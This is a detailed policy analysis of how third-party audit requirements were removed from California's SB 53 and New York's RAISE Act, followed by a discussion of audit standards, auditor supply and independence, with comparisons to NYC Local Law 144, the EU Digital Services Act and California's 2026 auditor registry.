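Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, came closest to explaining where the amendments came from when he said the final round was the result of "negotiations both with the Governor's admin and stakeholders". Wiener also said he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the administration. So the governor's office took part in the talks that produced the final bill, but these statements don't establish whether it asked for the audit requirement to be removed. Billen was describing the whole package of amendments, and if the requirement had already been removed by September 2, his "final round" may not have included that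 change.

Legislators and officials gave no specific public reason for removing the audit in either hearing or in the committee and floor analyses. The most plausible explanation is political. The governor had vetoed Wiener's previous AI bill, and colleagues had told Wiener to settle with the opposition. The audit would have been one of the easier provisions to give up because it was a recent addition that he had never publicly championed. This explanation is an inference from circumstances, and it leaves open whether industry, the governor's office or both insisted on the removal.

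Billen also said that the amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. That claim is defensible, since the working group had not proposed compulsory audits, but in July the committee had used the same recommendations to justify adding the audit requirement. The committee had also used the phrase "trust but verify" to argue for audits. The AI developer Anthropic used the same phrase in its September letter of support, which the floor analysis reprints, but wrote that SB 53 implemented the principle "through disclosure requirements".

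Despite the concession, the main trade associations (CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, but the committee passed it 12–1. The Assembly passed it 59–7 on September 12 and the Senate passed it 29–8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29.

### What else the September amendments removed

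Removing the audit requirement was one of many changes that weakened the bill. Several others listed by the Privacy Committee reduced the number of companies with the full set of duties, or the chance that more would join them. The revenue threshold rose, so a developer with $200 million in revenue, for example, would no longer have to publish a safety framework. The bill stopped covering large developers' smaller models. The Attorney General lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and the Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the Legislature each year. But the changes also required developers below the revenue threshold to publish a basic transparency report.

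Other changes reduced what companies had to report and what they risked if they failed:

- Some safety incidents now counted only if they caused harm. In July, a developer would have had to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. By September it had to do so only if the theft led to death or injury.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally. They would send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence.
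- The ban on false or misleading statements gained an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protections that employees kept.

The remaining items narrowed definitions, added exemptions (such as one for publicly accessible information) and barred local governments from passing their own rules on frontier models.

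The July text would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that assess catastrophic risk from taking their concerns to the Attorney General. The September analysis describes protections only for certain employees. An outside tester who found something alarming would therefore have had less legal protection than under the July text, and the bill no longer required an auditor who might find the problem independently.

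At about the time legislators removed the requirement for an auditor to check whether developers followed their protocols, they spelled out the duty to follow them. The July wording required developers to write, implement and publish a protocol. The analysis of the September 2 text adds that they must "comply with" it, and the final act kept those words.

The act kept only two brief references to third parties, one in the rules for frameworks and one in the rules for transparency reports. The July text would also have required developers to say how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. A developer that hired a third party to assess a model would have had to publish the results and disclose how much access the assessors had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and what limits it had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public.

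The hypothetical company would then have had to disclose how long its outside biologists had access to the model and whether they were free to discuss their findings.

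## When was the audit requirement cut from New York's RAISE Act?

New York legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before they voted on it, probably on June 9, 2025, three days before both houses passed the bill. The bill had no audit requirement when it reached Governor Kathy Hochul, who negotiated a complete rewrite that December, though at least one later account attributes the removal to negotiations after passage. The timing affects who could have agreed to drop the audit, because in June the bill was still in committee and its sponsors were preparing it for a vote.

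### The clause as introduced

Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the bill on March 5, 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a matching one on March 27. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, gives the four things Bores's memo said AI labs needed to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Bores also told City & State (2025) in March that a lab's safety plan "needs to be audited by a third party". He made the audit part of his public case for the bill, while Scott Wiener never championed the one in SB 53.

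The clause in the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to "large developers", companies of any revenue that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model (knowledge distillation) also counted. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Gounardes introduced, contained the same clause.

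Every large developer would have had to hire a third party each year for an independent audit. This duty would have begun when the act took effect, 90 days after it became law. A company that became a large developer later would have had 90 days from then. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given developers and auditors more than four years to prepare.

The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's whole section on developers' duties. Some duties could be checked against records, such as publishing a safety and security protocol, reviewing it every year and reporting safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. As with SB 1047, the auditor would also have had to judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, because the bill required "appropriate safeguards" and prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill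 defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

The bill's sponsors seem to have borrowed much of the audit clause from SB 1047. As in that bill, the report had to describe the steps the developer had taken to comply, any noncompliance and how to correct it, and the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor had to sign it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full report. The developer also had to keep the full report for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

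A new provision required the developer to tell the Attorney General, along with each audit report, how much it had spent on computing to train its frontier models. The maximum fine was 5 per cent of that amount for a first violation and 15 per cent for a later one. A company that had spent $1 billion could have faced a fine of up to $50 million for skipping an audit, even if nobody had come to harm. Under SB 1047, a missed audit would seldom have led to a fine.

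The RAISE Act's audit clause was less detailed than SB 1047's in other ways. Auditors had to follow "best practices", but the bill created no board or agency to decide what those were. It didn't define independence, and it set no separate penalty for an auditor who lied. The complaint that auditors had no standards to work from would have been stronger against the RAISE Act than against SB 1047, which had ordered a state agency to write rules.

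### Two rounds of amendments

New York marks each amended version of a bill with a letter, so print A is the first revision and print B the second. Open States' *A 6453* and Open States' *S 6953*, which record the bills' progress, give the dates of the 2025 prints:

| Text | Date | Annual audit required? |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | March 5, 2025 (Assembly); March 27 (Senate) | Yes |
| Print A | May 16 (Assembly); June 3 (Senate) | Probably |
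| Print B | June 9 (both houses) | No |
| Passed by both houses, as Senate print B | June 12 | No |
| Signed by Hochul | December 19 | No |
| Chapter amendment | March 27, 2026 | No |

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the B print, omits the audit clause. The introduced bill let a developer redact "a safety and security protocol or audit report", while the B print mentions only the protocol. The B print also drops the duty to report computing costs and replaces percentage-based maximum fines with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as reprinted the same day, has no audit clause either.

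A few phrases from the older text survived. Developers still had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The introduced bill had required a protocol specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The B print instead required the protocol to enable "the large developer or third party to comply" with the act. This wording makes little sense, because the act no longer gave third parties any duty to comply with, and it looks like a hasty edit.

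Two clues suggest that the clause was still in print A. In a talk published as *Frontier Model Safety*, Bores said that companies would have to have their protocols "audited by a third party, not the government". He said the June 12 deadline was less than two weeks away, which dates the talk to about two weeks or more after the Assembly's A print appeared. A sponsor would normally know if his own bill had dropped one of its four main requirements. In July 2025, the California Assembly's privacy committee also cited the RAISE Act as an example of a bill with an audit requirement, with a footnote linking to an A print.

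Both clues are indirect. Bores may have been using an old summary, and a committee can cite a document without reading it closely. The audit requirement was therefore probably cut on June 9. It cannot have been cut later, because the B print is the text that both houses passed.

### The reasons given in June

Within days of the vote, MultiState reported the change in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). It wrote that "recent amendments" had removed two of the four original requirements, the third-party audit and the protection for employees who flag risks. It said the audit had "raised concerns regarding costs and effectiveness for model developers", but did not name anyone who had raised these concerns or explain why an audit would be ineffective.

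Bores said the whistleblower section was cut because his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in it. That reasoning doesn't apply to audits, because the protections he cited concern employees and don't require outside inspection of AI companies. Neither he nor Gounardes seems to have given a public reason for dropping the audit, in June or later.

The sponsors may have dropped the audit requirement to reach agreement in time for a vote. Bores had called June 12 the bill's deadline, and the final print appeared three days before it. Several of the other June changes also eased the bill for developers, which is consistent with this explanation. For example, companies that were only planning to train their first frontier model no longer had to publish a protocol beforehand. But this is a guess about motives, and it doesn't explain who had objected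 to the audit.

MultiState also noted that California's working group on frontier AI published its final report just after the vote. MultiState read the report as recommending third-party audits, although the group did not propose that states require them.

### How a chapter amendment works

A New York governor can change a bill after the legislature has passed it. The state constitution gives the governor 10 days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session. But it sets no deadline for sending the bill to the governor, and by custom legislators wait until the governor asks for it. A controversial bill can sit for months while legislators and the governor negotiate. The RAISE Act passed on June 12 and did not reach Hochul until December 9.

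If the governor wants changes, she can negotiate them with the sponsors and the legislative leaders. She then signs the original bill unchanged, and the leaders introduce a second bill containing the agreed changes. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because New York numbers each new law as a chapter of that year's laws. It may correct a technical error or replace the entire act. MultiState notes that no formal rule requires the legislature to pass the agreed amendment, although no legislature has refused to.

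The threat of a veto gives Governor Hochul much of her bargaining power. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the process as her essentially agreeing to sign bills instead of vetoing them. She has used it more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, by MultiState's count.

### The December rewrite

Hochul's opening proposal replaced the RAISE Act's text with one almost identical to SB 53, which California had enacted that September without an audit requirement. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported this, citing people who had seen the document. One person familiar with the talks listed what the bill would lose, including the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the requirement for detailed safety standards and the coverage of future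 foreign models, but did not list the audit requirement.

The two sides seemed stuck at first because, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor treated her proposal as a best offer and legislators could not accept so much weakening. They eventually agreed to start from California's text and strengthen parts of it. Companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. Their safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, and a new state office would oversee the law. The sponsors gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models and the threshold based on computing costs, which would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue.

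Route Fifty's account of these gains and losses also omits audits. An omission in a news story is weak evidence alone, but this one fits the printed texts, which show that the sponsors had already removed the audit requirement in June, before the December deal. They could have asked for it back, but nothing in either report suggests that they did. Bores presented the deal as proof that California's law was "merely a first step", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country.

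Hochul signed the original bill on December 19. Amending bills followed in January 2026, including Gounardes's S8828, which he introduced on January 8, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The amendment became law on March 27. It also delayed the act's effective date from March 2026, 90 days after the December signing, to January 1, 2027.

### Why some accounts give a later date

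*Show Your Work* (2026), which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights published after Illinois enacted its audit requirement, states that New York "had initially passed a similar audit requirement" and that the provision "was quietly stripped after months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence". MultiState's accounts from June 2025 and January 2026 instead attribute the removal to an earlier amendment.

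The bill texts support MultiState's account. The clearest evidence is the chapter amendment, whose Assembly version is *A. 9449*. It repeals the article "as proposed in legislative bills numbers S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B" and substitutes a new one. Those B prints contained no audit clause, so the amendment could not have removed one. MultiState also described the deletion in June, almost six months before Hochul sent back her proposal.

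The NYU centre is right that negotiations after passage weakened the act, and "quietly" is fair, since nobody seems to have defended the deletion in public. The December deal removed some provisions that would have helped an auditor. The new article does not require developers to record tests so that outsiders can repeat them, and it does not ban deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk. If New York adopts an audit later, the auditor will have fewer statutory duties to check than the 2025 bill contained.

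Others made the same mistake as the centre. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, published four days after the vote, listed third-party audits among the bill's requirements. It also gave the maximum penalty as $30 million, which was not in the introduced bill, so the writer had apparently seen a later text as well. The National Law Review (2025) published advice in June to "identify qualified auditors". Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, which criticised the act, described an independent review whose results the public could see. California's privacy committee made the same error in July.

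These errors probably arose because the sponsors had described the audit as a main feature of the bill for three months, and the legislature passed the bill only three days after the final print appeared. Anyone who relied on the March text or an early summary would have thought the bill still required an audit.

### What the law still requires of third parties

The version of the RAISE Act that applies from January 1, 2027 mentions third-party assessors in the same two places as SB 53. A large frontier developer must describe in detail in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and must state in its transparency reports how far third-party evaluators were involved.

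Morrison Foerster treats New York's framework requirements as identical to California's, but New York's "handles" is slightly stronger than California's "approaches". A company that wrote only that it values outside expertise would have a harder time arguing that this describes in detail how it handles the matter. It could probably still write that it handles the matter by testing models itself. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors list the use of third parties among the things the plans must describe, which a quick reader could mistake for a duty to hire them.

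The new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may give New York a way to ask more of developers. According to MultiState, the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" when it writes regulations. It could perhaps require developers to publish more about outside tests, but a power over reporting and publication does not obviously extend to making a company hire an auditor. The office must also publish a yearly report from 2028, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

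### The bill to restore an annual check

Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) on May 15, less than two months after the chapter amendment became law, without waiting for a recommendation. The bill would require every large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier", a new name for a third-party auditor, once a year to check whether the company had complied with its own framework. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced on July 29 at the request of Assembly Member Wright, has the same text.

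The verifier would have to report any noncompliance and point out where the framework was too vague to check properly. The July 2025 version of SB 53 had a similar rule about unclear promises. Unlike SB 53's clause, the New York bill would also require the verifier to say whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether any of its statements to the public or the government about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

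That last question would matter to the hypothetical company whose outside biologists tested a model five weeks older than the one it released. If the company had announced that it tested the released model as its framework required, the verifier would have to report both the broken promise and the inaccurate announcement. The verifier still wouldn't have to decide whether ten days of testing was long enough. In that respect the proposal requires less than Bores's original clause, which covered safeguards and unreasonable risk.

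The new bill sets much stricter rules on who can do the work. A developer could not make payment depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the verifier could have a financial stake in the other. Until the end of 2028, a developer could otherwise choose any verifier outside its own corporate group. The state office would have to write rules for accrediting verifiers by July 1, 2028, and only accredited verifiers could produce the yearly report from January 1, 2029. To qualify, a verifier would need expertise in both corporate compliance and frontier model safety, and would have to show that it could manage conflicts of interest. The office could also bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with a frontier developer for a period after they leave.

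The office would also have to decide how much access developers must give and what each report must contain at a minimum. It would review its rules every year in light of changes in the market for verifiers and the science of catastrophic risk. The 2025 clause covered access and contents only in general terms and left the conduct of the audit to "best practices". The new bill seems to be a serious response to the complaints about standards and auditors, but the first reports would still come before the accreditation rules, just as the first audits under SB 1047 would have come before the state's audit rules.

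The public would see less than under the 2025 clause. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing the report, and the developer would have to link to it. The full report would be exempt from public records requests, but the office and the Attorney General could inspect an unredacted copy. A developer that failed to hire a verifier would risk the same fines as for other violations of the act, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

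The Senate bill went to the Committee on Internet and Technology and the Assembly bill to the Committee on Science and Technology, the same committees that first received the RAISE Act. If the legislature passed the proposal before the RAISE Act takes effect, the duty to hire a verifier would begin 30 days after that date, at the end of January 2027, about eleven months before the Illinois audit duty begins.

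## Were there standards to audit against, and auditors to do the work?

In 2025, an auditor could have used existing professional standards to check whether an AI developer had kept its written safety promises, but there was no accepted standard for judging whether those promises were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Few organisations had the expertise for either job, although only a small number of companies would have needed an auditor. The complaints about missing standards and scarce auditors were therefore partly justified, much more so for some audit clauses than for others.

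### The case against auditing too soon

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, made this case most systematically. In a letter printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), it called AI auditing "nascent" and said the field lacked comprehensive standards for conducting audits, a framework to govern auditors' professional conduct, and sufficient resources. The letter concerned a bill to register AI auditors. A later version of the letter, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), said the association was most worried about a bill requiring audits of automated decision systems, and didn't mention frontier models.

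A coalition that included CalChamber and TechNet went further, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in its letter against the registry bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The coalition wanted auditors to have certified credentials, be legally accountable for misconduct and follow clear standards that courts and shareholders could rely on.

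The complaint about standards reflects a reasonable fear that an audit without agreed criteria could do harm. Two competent auditors might examine the same developer and reach opposite conclusions, and nobody could show which was wrong. The developer could then hire whichever auditor it expected to be lenient. Investors, customers and officials would see a signed report and might stop asking questions.

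The complaint about auditors is more practical, which is that a legal deadline doesn't produce experts. If only a few teams can examine a frontier developer properly, some companies may not find one in time, and others may hire a firm that doesn't understand the work. The same experts also test models for developers and governments, so reviewing compliance records leaves them less time to look for new dangers.

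These objections also applied to AI bills outside frontier AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several California bills whose earlier versions contained audit requirements, including SB 53, a bill on bias in health-care AI and two bills on companion chatbots. It inferred from the coalition's letter that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. That may well be true of the bills as a group, but the committee was interpreting one letter about a different bill, and it had not given this reason when it explained the changes to SB 53 in September 2025.

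### What an auditor needs from a standard

People in this debate use "standard" for several different things. An auditor needs criteria, which are the statements to compare the company's conduct with. The auditor also needs rules about evidence, a way to decide which failures are material (serious enough to affect the conclusion), and a form of opinion that readers will understand. The company that promised ten days of testing by outside biologists shows how unevenly the standards available in 2025 covered these needs:

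| What the auditor needs | The question in the example | What was available in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for compliance | Did outside biologists test the released model for ten working days? | The company's framework and the statute |
| Criteria for adequacy | Would ten days of testing protect the public? | No accepted standard |
| Rules about evidence | Is a manager's word enough, or must the auditor see the logs? | General assurance standards |
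| Materiality | Does a nine-day test count as a serious failure? | A familiar concept, but no agreed thresholds for AI safety |
| Form of opinion | How should the auditor report missing logs? | Established forms from accounting |

Accountants have long given opinions on matters other than financial statements, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions or the security of its data centres. The international standard ISAE 3000 and the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) cover how to plan this work, gather evidence and word the conclusion, whatever the subject.

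ISAE 3000 also distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to state that the company complied. Limited assurance takes less work, and the accountant says only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. A law that requires an "audit" without specifying the level leaves room for the less thorough one.

Both sets of standards require suitable criteria, precise enough that another accountant would reach much the same answer, but someone else has to supply those criteria. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC 42001, which partly supplies such criteria for AI. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews, and outside bodies can certify that a company follows it. ISO added requirements for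 those certifying bodies in July 2025.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a risk. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* mentions companies that have already invested in outside audits under the NIST and ISO frameworks.

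These documents mostly concern how a company organises itself. An ISO auditor could confirm that somebody was responsible for biological risk and had reviewed it on schedule. Neither ISO nor NIST sets a limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen, so an auditor could not use their documents to decide whether the model that gave usable help on 14 per cent of the steps was safe to release.

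### Could the company's own promises serve as the standard?

A compliance audit largely didn't require new technical standards, because the developer's framework supplies the criteria and general assurance standards supply the method. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the auditor would mainly have had to determine whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol.

It is harder to judge whether a deviation is material. The missing day probably doesn't matter if the biologists finished their work in nine days, but it matters a great deal if they ran out of time before testing the most dangerous steps. Only someone who understands the test can tell these cases apart, so even a compliance audit needs some scientific judgment. A legislature can reduce the difficulty by requiring auditors to report every deviation with its explanation and letting readers decide how serious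 each one is. The SB 53 clause added to the difficulty by using the word "substantially" without defining it.

The objection about missing standards applied much more strongly to requirements that auditors assess adequacy. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both contained such requirements, but only SB 1047 required a state agency to write rules for auditors. The objection therefore applies most to the RAISE Act's clause and least to SB 53's, yet legislators removed both within three months of each other.

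Some experts did not think standards had to come before audits. In a 2024 report quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, observed that audits were already spreading while technical standards were still in development. The agency wanted auditors to follow consensus standards where they existed. Where none did, it advised auditors to "show their work so that they too are subject to evaluation" by disclosing their methods and how they ensured their independence.

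This kind of openness would make lenient auditors easier to catch. But it depends on publication, and SB 53's July clause would have kept both the full reports and the summaries from the public. The clause's criteria needed few outside standards, but the clause would also have ruled out the agency's remedy for missing standards.

Anthropic, which would have had to undergo these audits, also argued for learning by doing. In 2024 the company wrote that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today", and that the way to find out was to prototype a testing regime. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the 2024 passage alongside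 this later position.

Anthropic's June proposal also asked government to develop and publish standards for evaluators, so even a company that favoured compulsory outside checks thought the standards were unfinished. Under the proposal, evaluators would publish a review of each developer's risk report, covering the quality of the analysis and whether they agreed with its overall estimate of the risk. Evaluators can give a reasoned opinion like this without a pass mark, but readers would have to assess the argument themselves rather than rely on a certificate.

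The fullest attempt to fill the gap so far is the January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The paper's assurance levels would help an auditor explain how far it had relied on the company's own statements, which addresses the rules about evidence and the form of opinion. The levels have no official status, though, and don't include agreed limits on dangerous capabilities.

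### How many auditors, for how many companies?

Published counts of AI auditors are rough and mostly concern other kinds of AI. In April 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that many AI auditing firms already existed and named three: Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl. That August, Miller (2025), in *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy*, found only a handful of companies offering independent audits to makers of automated decision tools. Neither source counted the firms that could audit a frontier developer.

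The skills for a frontier audit existed, but in different places:

- Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know how to test models for dangerous abilities, but they are small and have limited experience of formal compliance work.
- Large accounting firms have many staff who know how to gather evidence and document a conclusion, but few who could judge whether a biology test was sound.
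- Security firms can examine whether an intruder could steal a model or an employee could alter the logs.
- Government institutes in Britain and the United States have technical staff who test frontier models, but companies can't hire them as private auditors.

A joint team, like the one SB 53's July clause required, could cover most of the work.

The committee offered other signs that the field would grow. It listed professional bodies that certify individuals, including the Institute of Internal Auditors, though a certificate in auditing doesn't show that its holder can assess a frontier model. It also cited a 2024 survey by KPMG, an accounting firm that sells audits, in which 91 per cent of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. The survey is evidence about demand for audits rather than the supply of auditors.

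But the bills would not have required many auditors. If ten companies each needed six auditors for three months, the audits would take 15 person-years of work annually. Doubling all three figures would raise that to 120. These numbers are invented, but the total number of auditors was probably less of a problem than the shortage of people with specialist expertise, such as biologists who can test a model for weapons risks. A law covering automated decision systems would apply to far more companies, so the Business Software Alliance's complaint about resources is more convincing there.

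The likely harm from a shortage of auditors also depends on the law's design. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 required an auditor's certificate before release, so a shortage could have delayed products. Under the later clauses, a shortage would have led to late reports, high fees or poor work, but would not have stopped a launch.

The RAISE Act's original 90-day start would also have left developers little time to find a qualified firm, let alone time for new firms to form. This objection was much weaker against SB 53, because its audits would not have started until 2030.

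### Who pays the auditor, and what can the auditor see?

The small number of developers makes independence harder to protect. A specialist auditor that depends on five or ten AI companies might lose a large share of its income by giving one of them a bad report, and might scare off the others too, whereas an accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one. Many of the best-qualified people have also worked for a developer, or may hope to.

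Legislators can restrict the most obvious conflicts of interest by forbidding fees that depend on the result, barring auditors from checking systems they helped build, and making staff wait before joining a company they have audited. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another next year.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal asked instead for government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill the same month. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have had a federal centre license the auditors, receive their results and suspend those who broke its rules. Developers would still have hired the auditors, twice a year, but the auditors would also have had to satisfy the centre.

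Independent evaluators can do little without access. The evaluators Anthropic proposes would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, and could question the company. They would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise publish their concerns, including any about how the developer treated them. This matters because outsiders often can't prove that a company withheld something, but they can at least tell the public what they asked for and did not get.

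### Does a mandate create its own auditors?

Supporters of audits believed that requiring them would create a supply of auditors. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "the creation of new markets causes human beings to pivot to fill the void". The closest American precedent is New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection credited with largely creating the existing AI audit firms.

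New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law did not specify how to calculate bias, so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to write the rules. It postponed enforcement twice while it did so, from January to July 2023.

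The rules made the audit narrow and easy to repeat. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, the auditor works out how often the tool selects candidates and divides that rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law has no pass mark, so an employer with a poor ratio may keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure. (Other discrimination laws still apply.)

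The requirement got the city to write a standard, and firms offered the audits, but few employers posted audit reports. For the 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers, which turned up 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, because the rules cover only tools that dominate the hiring decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation.

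The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had done little to clear up this doubt. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. It checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

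This record is encouraging for frontier AI because it shows that a requirement can draw firms into a field and push officials to define the work. Enforcement should also be easier, because regulators would be watching a few large companies whose coverage depends mainly on computing power and revenue. But the New York rules standardised the audit by reducing it to a calculation, and no similar calculation exists for whether a company's safeguards would stop someone trying to build a weapon. Skill at measuring bias in hiring also doesn't qualify a firm to investigate that question.

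### The European Union's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act is a better comparison because its auditors examine how very large companies manage risks to society. Article 37 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply with the act's main duties and any codes of conduct they have joined. The European Commission named the first 19 services subject to these rules in April 2023.

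The duties include assessing serious risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and adopting "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. An auditor must judge whether the measures fit that description. European legislators thus required audits of adequacy as well as compliance, without waiting for an accepted standard of how safe a social network should be.

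They were more careful about the auditors. A firm can't audit a platform if it has sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it must agree not to sell any for 12 months after the audit. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The audit opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it isn't simply "positive", the platform has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report, but it can remove some confidential material.

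The Commission's detailed rules on how to conduct the audits came into force in February 2024, about halfway through the first year the audits covered, but the first reports still appeared that autumn. Large accounting firms did much of the work, which suggests that requiring audits by law quickly draws established firms into a new kind of auditing, at least when the clients are wealthy and the work resembles what those firms already do.

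Standards remained a weakness. The Commission's rules specify how auditors should gather evidence and what level of assurance they should reach, but set no numerical limits for the risks themselves. Each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks that the platform uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can challenge these, but a company that chooses the benchmarks has a good chance of influencing the result.

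A frontier AI law could copy much of this arrangement, including the rules on conflicts, the fixed forms of opinion and the duty to answer recommendations, but the expertise would be harder to copy. A platform's auditor can study records of how millions of people used the service. The catastrophes covered by the AI laws have not happened, so a frontier auditor would often have to rely on tests of what might happen. The EU also has a regulator that doesn't have to accept the auditor's opinion as final. The regulator has its own investigators and can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

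### California's auditor registry

Newsom signed two bills about auditors on September 9, 2026, almost a year after he signed SB 53 without its audit requirement. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a registry and rules of conduct for auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a separate designation for organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. Bauer-Kahan said the state could not expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The headline overstates the laws, because neither requires an AI company to have an audit.

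AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to open the auditor registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law".

An auditor must tell the agency which California laws it audits under and what accreditations it holds. It must also submit its standard operating procedure, with references to the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency will publish this information, though auditors can redact trade secrets. Developers and critics could then compare auditors' methods, roughly as the federal telecommunications agency had recommended.

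Registration doesn't involve an examination. The agency must state prominently that it does not endorse the auditors on its list. The act relies on auditors to assign each job to a team with the right knowledge and skills. A poor auditor could register and keep working until someone complained. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General, but the act sets no fines of its own.

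Its response to the complaint about standards is cautious. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards suited to the system, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where none exist, this rule gives the auditor nothing to follow. The act makes up for some of that through what the report to the company must contain:

- the scope, objectives and results of the audit, with the evidence for the results;
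- possible remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the company followed its own internal safety standards and protocols, if they fall within the scope;
- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it had;
- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the act's requirements.

Under these rules, the hypothetical company's auditor would have to record that logs were missing and report that the company had tested the wrong version of its model. But the act doesn't give the auditor a right to demand the logs, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

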